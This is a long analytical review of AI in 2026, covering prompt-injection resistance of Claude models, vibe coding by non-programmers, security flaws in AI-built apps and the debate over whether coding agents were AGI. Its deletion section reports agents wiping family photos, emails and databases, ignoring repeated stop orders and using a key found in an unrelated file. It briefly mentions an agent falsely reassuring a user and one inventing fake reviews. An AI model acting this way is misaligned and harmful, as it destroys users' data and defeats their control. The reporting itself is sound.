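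The models have become much harder to fool. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts to fool it in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards. Office work through a browser was therefore much riskier than programming with the same model.

Opus 5, released in July, seems to have closed most of that gap. Attacks on it failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On a different test, attackers with ten attempts had succeeded against Opus 4.5 about a third of the time. But no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an attacker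 who can email thousands of people doesn't need a high success rate.

### Deleted files

Better resistance to attackers does not protect users from an agent's own mistakes, and the best-known data losses of 2026 involved no attacker.

In February the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Claude admitted the mistake in a message that Futurism quoted from Davidov's screenshot. Its script had removed the folder, which Claude had mistaken for a separate, empty one. The virtual machine didn't protect the photos because they were on the desktop, which Davidov had given Cowork access to. The command also bypassed the Trash. NDTV reported that Davidov recovered the files, which numbered more than 15,000,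 through iCloud with Apple's help. Nolan had written two weeks earlier that Anthropic had added protection against deletion after another user lost files, so either the protection didn't cover this case or Davidov didn't have it yet.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email without confirming and continued despite repeated orders to stop, so she had to shut it down at the computer it ran on (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026)). Yue thought her large inbox had triggered compaction and that the resulting summary had left out her instruction. She said in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had also removed the lines telling the agent to be proactive. A hook like Steve Yegge's, which blocked a command outright,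 would have been safer than an instruction that compaction could remove.

Programmers also lost data. In March, Claude Code deleted two and a half years of data belonging to Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, while moving his website between servers. It had used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes whole servers with a few commands, and it deleted the backups too, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).

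A month later, an agent running Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the agent had found the necessary key in an unrelated file. Steinberger's assistant had similarly found his OpenAI key and used it to transcribe a voice message. Owners who want agents to solve problems this way have to be careful about which files and keys the agents can access.

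In his March round-up, Mowshowitz advised users to keep agents away from Terraform and to always make backups first. But the PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database, as Grigorev's agent had. A backup is reliable only if the agent cannot delete it, as with a copy on an unplugged drive.

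## People who had never programmed make software

Some newcomers wanted Claude Code to make a program they could keep, not just do a single job. Olson reported that many people who had never learned to code posted in January about making their first program.

### Wallpaper, books and door handles

On 9 January Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who host the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, showed what they had made with Claude Code over the holidays and asked listeners for their own projects. A week later they described their favourites, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Jonathan Haidt Strikes Again + What You Vibecoded + An Update on the Forkiverse* (2026).

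Faye Bell, who sells wallpaper to interior designers, used to work out by hand in Photoshop or InDesign how much wallpaper a wall needed. With no coding experience, she made a calculator for her website that her clients now use to get the amount and a diagram of the layout themselves. She pays nothing for hosting.

Sarah Haggard started by cataloguing her books over the winter break so her husband wouldn't buy duplicates. She ended up with a public website that recommends books to suit a visitor's mood and lets people create accounts. The founder of Goodreads, the book-review site, agreed to talk to her about it.

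Joe, a welder with a high school education, had spent several months teaching himself to build tools for his business. He made an MCP server that lets Claude track his jobs, help with estimates and organise contracts. He also connected Claude to his 3D modelling program and built agents that look for work in his area.

Simon offered his four children a dollar for each of the 70 kitchen handles they replaced, and made a web app to keep score. One child replaced 44 and another none. Gina made herself a website in about three hours.

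The hosts chose these stories from their email and relied on the listeners' accounts. They mentioned no difficulties except Roose's. According to The Applied AI Observer's *Journalists Learn to Vibe Code* (2026), he had made a replacement for Pocket, a discontinued app for saving articles, in about two hours. When he released it publicly, it exposed his credentials for several websites, and he had to ask Claude to remove them. People began requesting new features about five minutes after the release.

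Ben Cohen and Joanna Stern, Wall Street Journal columnists with almost no coding experience, used Claude Code to make a web page and had professionals check their work. The page was an article about vibe coding, presented as an exchange of text messages, with buttons that changed its appearance from an iPhone chat to 1990s AOL Instant Messenger. Stern described the page to Claude Code and within minutes had a version she considered halfway to the published one. They finished in two days, while similar projects at the paper can take weeks.

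A colleague who builds interactive pages said in *Vibe Coding Could Change Everything* (2026), an episode of the paper's podcast The Journal, that the code was about 80% finished and looked as if it dated from the late 1990s. Readers couldn't use the page properly with a keyboard, and it would have made no sense in a screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people. The code also had a few bugs, and its styles would have spoiled the rest of the page. The columnists probably wouldn't have noticed most of this, because the page looked right to them.

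*An experiment in vibe coding* (Lawson, 2025) describes similar faults in an app that Lawson's wife had started with Bolt, another vibe-coding tool. Lawson, a programmer, moved the app to Claude Code and asked for better accessibility, and Claude added unnecessary labels. He also saw that a beginner could get stuck where his debugging experience helped him describe a fault precisely or realise that Claude needed a screenshot to see it.

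### The case for software made by its users

Axios estimated that, until recently, 99% of people had to rely on software made by others. Companies usually make a program only if enough customers want it, so a wallpaper seller who needed an unusual calculation had to hire a programmer, adapt a general product or keep doing it by hand. If she can describe what she needs and get a working program in an evening, the small market no longer matters.

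A program for one person also needs much less work than a commercial product. Deepfates, a pseudonymous poster on X, argued that nobody had to "ship" software any more, because it only had to be useful to its owner, not serve huge numbers of people or run without interruption. Simon's handle counter did what his family needed, though it would have failed as a commercial product.

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expected bespoke software to replace a few huge products that served the whole world. In Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence*, Deni Ellis Béchard compared Claude Code to Excel and to GarageBand, which brought music production to amateurs. He had often got stuck with earlier vibe-coding tools on problems that a better coder could easily have solved, but Claude Code fixed each problem he described. The comparison with Excel seems right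 for the drawbacks as well as the benefits. Spreadsheets let people without programming experience build useful tools, but many offices came to depend on formulas that nobody had checked.

Joe Fabisevich volunteers at Pursuit, which trains people from below the poverty line for technology jobs. Fabisevich (2026) argued in *The Claude Code Moment* that directing an agent takes clear thinking and creativity and has little to do with writing code. His students succeeded after hundreds of hours of work over nine months with dedicated teachers, which suggests that people from many backgrounds can learn to make software this way, though perhaps not quickly.

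### Cost, confidence and upkeep

The terminal put many people off, and Claude Code cost at least $20 a month. The desktop app made the terminal less of an obstacle, and Béchard found it the easiest way for people who didn't code to start. Cowork also let beginners avoid the terminal. Whether the price is high depends on the alternative. Newton cancelled a $200-a-year Squarespace subscription after building a website in about an hour, but a year of Claude would cost $240. He saves money only if he also uses Claude for other things, or cancels it once the site is finished. $20 is very little for Bell, who might otherwise have hired a programmer.

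Many of the early beginners also had some connection to technology. Roose and Newton are technology journalists, Newton's partner works at Anthropic, and their listeners chose a technology podcast. Stern was the Journal's technology columnist and could ask professional developers for help. The maker of The Art of Rules, a free drawing app, isn't a programmer but "programmed in the distant past", according to Mediatinker's *What it's like to Vibe Code*. Claude wrote the app in a couple of days, after its maker had spent a year working out what it should do and who it was for.

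Some people had little use for custom software. Jasmine Sun, quoted on the podcast Galaxy Brain, realised how many of her problems were not "software shaped". Playing with Claude also delayed one of her posts by a week. But Newton, who had expected to run out of ideas after one or two projects, kept thinking of more. The benefit probably depends on whether someone has a repetitive task with clear rules, as Bell did.

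Programs also need upkeep. An app can stop working when a service it depends on changes, and its owner may not know why. *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* (Mims, 2026) reported that Mario Zechner, the critic of unread code, expected many small startups that relied on vibe coding to fold. The owner of a small personal tool is better off, because they will notice most failures and can ask Claude to fix them or start again. Simon's counter needs no upkeep now that the handles are on, but a fault in Joe's estimates could cost him money before he notices it.

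### How beginners fared

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides much better evidence than the podcast stories. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts, inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, and judged whether each session succeeded. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation.

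In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%. The gap is surprisingly small, but occupation is a poor measure of programming experience, since a scientist or financial analyst may have written code for years. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and it didn't know whether anyone used the programs afterwards.

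Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. People Claude rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for some other reason could make its user look like a novice.

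"Novice" here describes how well someone knows the task, not how well they code. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Bell would probably have counted as an expert on her own calculator, and this kind of knowledge may be why people did so well with software for their own work.

Beginners had more trouble checking the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders in February, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and recognised its limits. But about 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. Less experienced people more often asked the AI to try again instead of debugging, and had more trouble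 understanding the code when it failed.

The researchers called vibe coding "partially democratising", because it spreads the ability to make software further than the ability to judge it. They recruited people through an online survey service, so they can't tell from their sample how common vibe coding is among the public. The categories of experience were also blurry, since 25 of the 96 people whom the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire had described their experience differently about four weeks before.

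### Security flaws in vibe-coded apps

A flaw in a program that runs only on its maker's computer will rarely hurt anyone else. The danger is greater when the program is online and stores other people's data. A calculator that takes only the size of a wall has little worth stealing, but the maker of a site with user accounts has to protect those accounts.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) collected 9,041 open-source apps written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions. The researchers picked 200 at random from the 984 web apps that were online and had AI agents search them for security flaws. Two of the researchers then checked each possible flaw. They confirmed 1,186 flaws across 91% of the 200 apps, and about two-thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity.

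One app let visitors log in with any registered email address, because the agent had left a note to add the password check later and never did. In another, the agent followed instructions in the maker's CLAUDE.md file to protect a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher and publish it with the code. More than half of the flaws broke rules that the request hadn't mentioned, such as the rule that passwords be stored in scrambled form, and a beginner is unlikely to ask for a protection they have never heard of.

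The study had no comparable group of human-written apps, so it can't show that vibe coding made software less secure. It also didn't establish who made the apps, and some of them may have been experienced programmers. Still, the apps were public, so anyone could attack them.

The researchers then tested ways to prevent such flaws. They restored 70 projects to how they were before a particular flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw came back. They ran each variation 210 times, using GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, unless they were testing another model.

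| Change to the short, non-expert request | How often the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Add a security skill | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Use a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Even a beginner can ask for production-ready code, and doing so cut the rate by more than half. Detailed instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them too literally. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had identified the risk and still delivered insecure code. Better habits would help beginners but wouldn't make their apps safe. Deng and colleagues advised treating such apps as prototypes.

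The best-known failure of the winter was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he hadn't written a single line of code. On 31 January the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database (*Hacking Moltbook*). The site's public code contained a key to the database. Publishing such a key is normal and safe if the database has rules about which records each visitor may see, but Moltbook's had none. The database exposed 35,000 email addresses, private messages, and 1.5 million access tokens that would let an attacker post as any agent.

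Moltbook's team fixed the security holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message. The founder was a technology entrepreneur who said he had a vision for the technical architecture. If even he could miss such a basic setting, a beginner certainly could too.

In May the security firm Red Access reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which (1.3%) contained sensitive company data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Axios confirmed several leaks, including one of a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Red Access also found conversations with patients at a care facility for children. Non-experts had often made the apps, according to OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026).

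WIRED reported lower numbers from the same research. More than 5,000 apps had practically no access controls, and nearly 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data, according to PPC Land. Replit and Base44 objected that a public app isn't a security breach, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. That may be a fair answer for some apps, but surely nobody meant to publish conversations with patients. Red Access said some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Making apps private by default would fix that without requiring users to learn about security.

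### Who was making software by late 2026

Software workers were still the largest occupational group in Anthropic's data, which ends in April. People in business and finance came next, followed by those in arts, design and media. Management, sales and legal work were the fastest-growing occupations outside software. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so users were probably getting stuck less often. Software workers and everyone else both became more successful, but the gap between them didn't narrow.

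Beginners also had many alternatives to Claude Code. One of them, Lovable, reported more than 8 million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, though a new app may be an experiment that its maker abandons within minutes. Even among the more substantial projects that Deng and colleagues collected, only 11% were online.

By autumn people could learn vibe coding much as they might learn to use a spreadsheet. An educator in Bucharest with no software background took an online Google course, made more than 20 practice projects, and then built an app for managing school trips in Google AI Studio. She wrote a specification, tested the app and corrected its bugs. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) reports that the tool still made significant mistakes, but that she got the app she needed without an expert's help. She had prepared far more than Gina, but an app for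 school trips is also much harder to get right than a personal website.

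## The claim that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 was AGI

Some observers thought that letting anyone create software by describing it in plain English mattered for far more than helping beginners. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (May 2026), certain technology commenters on X came to agree in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived. The piece defined AGI as programs that match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks.

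People who argued about AGI that winter often meant different things by the term. Some asked whether the system was general enough to take on almost any kind of mental task. Others asked whether it did most work as well as people do, or whether it could learn from experience and keep at a job for weeks. A system could be general and still fall short on work and learning. The people announcing AGI mostly cited the system's generality or its programming ability, while their critics mostly cited its limits in other work, in learning and in long jobs.

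### The claims and their definitions

On 26 December Jackson Kernion, who had worked at Anthropic for more than four years, wrote that he had joined the company dreaming of building AGI and that "Opus 4.5 is as much AGI as I ever hoped for". SmarterX (2026), an AI education company, described the reactions as swift and polarised. The next day Kernion replied that the sceptics hadn't experienced Claude Code, which he said could "write arbitrary software", reliably fix its errors and "perfectly follow any given instructions".

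Nobody can refute the first post, because Kernion compared the model with his hopes without saying what they were. In the second, he made factual claims that were too strong. Claude Code had told Noam Brown that his poker solver was probably fine when the solver was miscounting hands. Even perfect programming ability would show general intelligence only if we also assume that whoever can write any program can do almost anything people do on a computer. Kernion also had an interest in praising the model, since his employer sells it.

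Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote on X that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was "basically AGI" because anyone could now "cause bespoke software engineering to occur" with quite high reliability and reasonable assurances of quality. He had grown tired of Claude taking over his computer to test programs, so he told it to set up a virtual machine. Claude then started the machine on its own whenever it needed one, which he found to be persuasive evidence in itself.

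Dean Ball seems to argue that anyone can have reliable software made on request, and that software can do nearly all the work people do on computers. On this argument, anyone can therefore have nearly all of that work done on request, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI.

Neither premise is quite true. Most of the vibe-coded apps that researchers later examined had security flaws, so a beginner's assurance of quality wasn't reliable. And a program can send an email, but somebody has to decide what the email should say and whether to send it. When the rules are clear, as with Faye Bell's wallpaper calculator, a program can do the whole job. Otherwise the model has to supply the judgement, and it can program very well without having any. For example, Claude Code built Ethan Mollick a working shop but filled it with fake reviews.

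Dean Ball was more careful in *Among the Agents*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that coding agents met "some definitions" of AGI, and he credited Gemini and Codex as well as Claude. He also wrote that the world was mostly unchanged because AGI is nearer the beginning of the AI story than the end. That is reasonable, but it makes the arrival of AGI a much smaller event than most people expected.

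On 4 January, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) made a very different case in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, arguing that the key word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general". Earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each did the one thing they were trained to do. Language models turned out to do a vast range of things, which surprised even their makers. Sloan concluded that language models are AGI and dated its arrival to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3.

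To support this, Sloan imagined someone visiting the GPT-3 researchers just after they published and showing them the models of 2026. He had no doubt that the researchers would call these models AGI. He may well be right, but people who see a new technology for only a few minutes tend to see what it can do before they find out where it fails.

If Sloan's argument is right, it counts against the idea that AGI arrived with Opus 4.5, because GPT-3 had already qualified five years earlier. His essay doesn't mention Claude Code. It also sets a low standard for "intelligence", since GPT-3 could attempt almost any writing task but was often wrong. Sloan conceded that the models had no access to the physical world and that they struggled with new puzzles that a person solves in minutes. He also acknowledged a strategic motive. He thought AI companies benefited from a goal that always needed a bit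 more money and electricity, and that declaring it reached would force them to say what came next.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made a weaker claim than her employee had. She told CNBC, referring to AGI, that "by some definitions of that, we've already surpassed that", and gave the example of coding, where she said Claude matched many of Anthropic's engineers. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quoted her calling the concept "maybe not wrong, but just outdated". She also said Claude still couldn't do many things people can, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*.

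Her first remark is weak because a definition that coding alone could satisfy would leave out the "general" in AGI. Her second is stronger. The term assumes that a machine's abilities will all reach the human level at roughly the same time, and when they don't, a single threshold can't describe the result. Sam Altman also suggested moving on from the term. On a podcast quoted by Windows Central, he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and defining superintelligence instead. Both may be right about the term, even though they run companies that would rather not have customers or regulators argue over it.

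### Sequoia's recruiter

On 14 January the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026* (2026), an essay stating that "AGI is here, now" and defining AGI as "the ability to figure things out". The essay divides this ability into three parts. A system needs knowledge, which models get from their original training and which produced ChatGPT in 2022. It must also reason over that knowledge, as OpenAI's o1 model did in late 2024, and keep trying until it reaches an answer, which Claude Code and other coding agents had begun to do well enough "in the last few weeks".

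Sequoia illustrated this with a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with outside developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, decides that it can't learn much from job titles, and searches YouTube for conference speakers instead. It finds more than 50, keeps those with engaged audiences, and then keeps the dozen or so who are lively on Twitter. It narrows the list to three who have recently been posting less, since they may be losing interest in their jobs. One has just taken a new job and another has just raised money for a company, so the agent drafts an email to the third, 31 minutes after it started.

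The story shows what Sequoia meant, but the essay doesn't name the founder or the agent, or say whether the woman replied. She might have been posting less because she was on holiday. A recruiter who shortlisted only her on that evidence would have been clever but wouldn't have finished the job.

Sequoia's argument is valid if one accepts its definition. But "figure things out" sets no standard for how many things, how hard they are, or how often the system succeeds, so almost any capable program could meet it. A system can also have knowledge, reasoning and persistence without having enough of each, and Sequoia admits that agents "hallucinate, lose context, and sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

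Parts of the essay are also hard to reconcile. It compares agents to people who can work for hours without supervision, but later says that founders' agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. It predicts that agents will reliably do a full day's work by 2028, based on the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of task they can do doubles about every seven months. That date fits the trend, since going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, or 28 months. But it also means that the agents Sequoia called AGI were more than two years away from reliably finishing a day's work.

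Sequoia wrote "We are investors" and disclaimed any authority to give a technical definition of AGI. It wanted founders to build companies around agents, and it listed several agents that readers could already "hire", including some from companies it had invested in.

### Whether the system was general

The first prominent reply to Sequoia came on 22 January from Lewis Liu, an AI scientist, entrepreneur and investor. He liked the distinction between AI that talks and AI that does things, and sent the essay to his co-founders. But in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, he called the AGI label dangerous because it might lead people to trust agents blindly.

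Liu's best example was the diplomatic crisis over Greenland that month. He showed several models a screenshot of the Wikipedia page about it, and they told him it was fabricated. When he cited news reports, ChatGPT told him to relax. This is a failure to cope with something new. A person might understandably doubt such strange news at first, but most people would change their minds after checking the sources. But Liu was testing chatbots, not Claude Code with Opus 4.5.

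Liu also objects that models reflect the politics of their makers and sometimes treat fixed facts as matters of taste. These objections are weaker, because people are also biased and inconsistent, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. His preferred term, "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", is an odd description of a system that could repair a charting library, find the manual for a lighting system and plan someone's day.

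In early February, four academics at the University of California San Diego and elsewhere defended the claim of generality in the journal Nature. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explained the three levels of evidence they proposed. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine when we don't demand it of people.

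Philosophers who discussed the article in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were mostly unconvinced. Tim Maudlin raised an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. In principle, an enormous table listing a good answer to every possible question would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Daniel Story thought the article changed its standard, since it defined AGI by what humans can do and then dismissed bodily skills as a human-centred requirement.

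*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) supports a related point with an experiment in which models and people often gave news sites the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models remained confident. The matching ratings had hidden this difference, which matters when something goes wrong. Claude Code's reassurance to Brown looks like the same overconfidence.

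Maudlin's table is a good reason not to treat behaviour as proof, but it has little bearing on Opus 4.5, which was clearly not looking up stored answers when it repaired Scott Shambaugh's charts. The system was general in the ordinary sense of the word. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were general too, as were the less impressive models of the previous two years. Generality therefore can't explain why so many people thought something had changed in December.

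Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, suggested a compromise. He described the models as having "jagged" expert-level competence, meaning they were excellent at many mental tasks and surprisingly bad at others. He wanted to judge them by what they got done, and noted that nobody requires a physicist to win a Nobel Prize before calling them intelligent. His label is clumsy, but it describes the evidence from January better than either "AGI" or "narrow".

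### Whether it could do most of people's work

OpenAI has long defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought AI might have met this definition "a year or two ago". In *The Art of Wanting*, Bau (2026) reasoned that most of the money paid for work now goes to people who find, move and process information, and that AI could do much of this work.

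He gave no count of jobs or tasks, and he overlooked two parts of the definition. "Outperforms" requires more than doing some version of the work, and "highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs someone to check it. A lot of information work also depends on meeting people, being trusted by them, or taking the blame when something fails. And a system that did office work perfectly would still not cover cooking, nursing or building.

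Quattrociocchi and colleagues responded by citing economic research. Studies of automation had found that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and one economist estimated that it would raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This research is useful evidence against claims that AI had already transformed the economy, but it dates from 2023 to 2025, so it can't show what Opus 4.5 could do in Claude Code.

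Philosophy of Computing's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* considered coding agents "a much more compelling case" for AGI than language models alone, though with limitations. It expected agents to do a significant share of what people do with computers, with the time needed to deploy them as the only obstacle. Programmers' experience that winter suggests there were other obstacles. The user who had noticed almost no change since August had given Claude Code a detailed specification for a note-taking app, then a minimal one, and neither worked. He guessed that the people calling it AGI happened to use it for a narrow set of tasks, while everyone else blamed their own lack of skill and kept quiet. The first half of his guess fits January's successful trials quite well.

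### Notes as memory

People get better at a job as they do it, but Opus 4.5 didn't, because using the model doesn't change it. Each session starts with the same model, and whatever it worked out in an earlier session is lost unless somebody saved it.

Defenders answered that the agent could write things down. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a user who dislikes something Claude does can put a reminder in CLAUDE.md, and that this felt like the beginning of continual learning. He quoted his friend Doug O'Laughlin, who predicted that Claude with 100 times the context window and 100 times the speed "will be AGI". That window would hold 20 million tokens, or about 15 million English words, enough for years of notes and correspondence. O'Laughlin was describing a future version of Claude, so even he didn't think Opus 4.5 was already AGI.

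Notes work well for facts and rules but less well for skill. A programmer who has spent a week hunting for a bug in a poker solver will suspect the next one sooner, but would struggle to write down exactly why. An agent may also lose or overlook an instruction, as Summer Yue's apparently did before it deleted her email. A context window 100 times larger would make that less likely but wouldn't guarantee that the model paid attention to the right instruction.

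David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, defended the models differently. He compared their forgetfulness to Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people unable to form new memories, and didn't think such deficits meant that someone lacked general intelligence. He is right, but a person with severe amnesia would have great difficulty holding most jobs, even with an excellent notebook. Duffy's defense of the system's intelligence therefore implies that it couldn't replace most workers.

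### Who sets the goal and notices the mistake

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also objected that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to define tasks, judge the results and correct them. Chen and colleagues accepted much of this, including that coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they argued that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it only answered when asked.

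That seems true of intelligence in general, but OpenAI's definition explicitly requires autonomy, so the oracle wouldn't satisfy it. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought general intelligence itself requires a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. He complained that the article hardly argued against this view.

Bau called what people still had to do "wanting", by which he meant understanding what a choice would lead to, specifying it, and recognising whether the result was what they had in mind. When he programmed with AI, he could handle about twenty times as much complexity for the same effort. At that scale he could no longer understand or specify everything in advance, so he had to notice what went wrong and try again. Mollick's shop went wrong at the specifying stage, because he hadn't thought to ask for honest advertising.

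Bau also argued that an AI's wants could never count in the way a person's do, however capable it became. He compared it to a houseplant, which nobody consults about urban planning even though it grows towards the sun. Andy Jones of Anthropic replied, "buddy _i_ am a plant growing towards the sun", meaning that he didn't recognise in himself the rich inner process Bau seemed to describe. Bau answered that he was talking about stakes, since people have to live with the results of their choices and an AI has nothing to lose.

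This part of the exchange is about who should decide, a question that no improvement in a model's abilities could settle. Bau's observation about noticing errors is the one that applies to Opus 4.5, because users often had to notice its errors themselves in the January trials.

### Whether people changed the definition

Critics suspected that the claims succeeded only because people had loosened the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues traced the original idea through Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They said later writers replaced this with test scores or economic value, partly for commercial reasons. Capraro complained in a tweet that such claims confuse scoring well on benchmarks with handling novelty. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduced the tweet on 18 February.

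The charge is fair to Sequoia, which made up a definition that the newest agents met. It is less fair to others, such as OpenAI, which published its economic definition in 2018, long before it had a product that might meet it. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is also a common and demanding definition, and the dispute with Chen and colleagues is mainly about whether the models meet it. Sloan suspected the opposite, that people in the industry kept adding requirements as the models met the old ones. Both probably happened, since the term had never had an agreed definition.

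### From February to December 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. A little over two weeks later, a programmer wrote on an AI forum that he and others had started to realise "AGI is here". To avoid being accused of moving the goalposts, he listed what he would have expected of AGI in 2018: that it could think, plan, achieve goals, and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He was confident that Claude met the first three criteria. On the fourth, he conceded that Claude couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributed this to the harness and thought that a few weeks of work and some advances in robotics would fix it.

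The claim depends mostly on the word "attempt", because a system can attempt nearly everything and fail at much of it. He called the result "minimum viable AGI" and admitted that it lacked full continual learning. He thought earlier models had been worse on all four counts, which made claims about them easier to dismiss. But he allowed that people should perhaps have declared AGI when Claude Code came out. Another forum user had noticed that models which seemed to plan well when programming "sputtered and got confused" on anything slightly unfamiliar, and wasn't sure that Opus 4.6 was much different.

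In June Shambaugh moved the date back to 16 January, the day Claude Code fixed his old bug. He later dropped the date from his essay's title, but the text still includes the line "We've reached AGI and are continuing to climb." He argued in The Shamblog that Claude had taken less than an hour to solve a problem he couldn't easily solve, in a field where he was credibly the world's leading expert. He considered this "intelligence by any metric that matters".

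It is strong evidence of intelligence but weak evidence of generality, because it comes from one problem in one program. To support the claim of generality, Shambaugh pointed out that developers everywhere were having similar experiences. But in June, with a much newer model to use, he still found the models "dramatically lacking". His date marks the day he was convinced, nearly eight weeks after the model became available.

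Shambaugh expected some people to withhold the label until AI could load a dishwasher, win an art contest or solve a landmark 80-year-old mathematical problem. A much bigger mathematical result soon followed. Sloan's *The human voice* (20 November 2026) praised the note in which Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In February, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, and said some of the problems had stayed open because few people cared about them. The second point does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also comes close to the highest level of evidence that Chen and colleagues proposed, which no model had reached when they wrote.

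Models also improved at the unfamiliar puzzles that Sloan had listed as a weakness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. By August, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games when it ran in ordinary Claude Code, compared with 30.2% on its own, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026). In Claude Code, it wrote small simulators of the games and deleted them when it had finished. Developers can study public games in advance, so hidden ones would be a better test. Still, the large difference between the scores supports Dean Ball's instinct that an agent able to write its own tools is much more general than the model alone, even if he was early in applying it to Opus 4.5.

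Models improved more slowly at running things over time. In Andon Labs' December test, the newest models lost money on every business they started, and one turned away a willing customer. If Opus 4.5 was AGI, then so are these later models, which can do far more but still make mistakes that a shop assistant wouldn't.

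## Anthropic's standing against OpenAI and Google

Most of the public hardly used Anthropic's products when people praised Claude Code that winter and announced that AGI had arrived. In December 2025, ChatGPT received about 68% of visits to generative AI sites, Google's Gemini 18% and Claude 2%, according to the web-traffic firm Similarweb. A year earlier, ChatGPT had about 87% and Gemini about 5%. OpenAI was therefore losing ground mainly to Google, and Altman's "code red" that month was about Gemini, not Claude.

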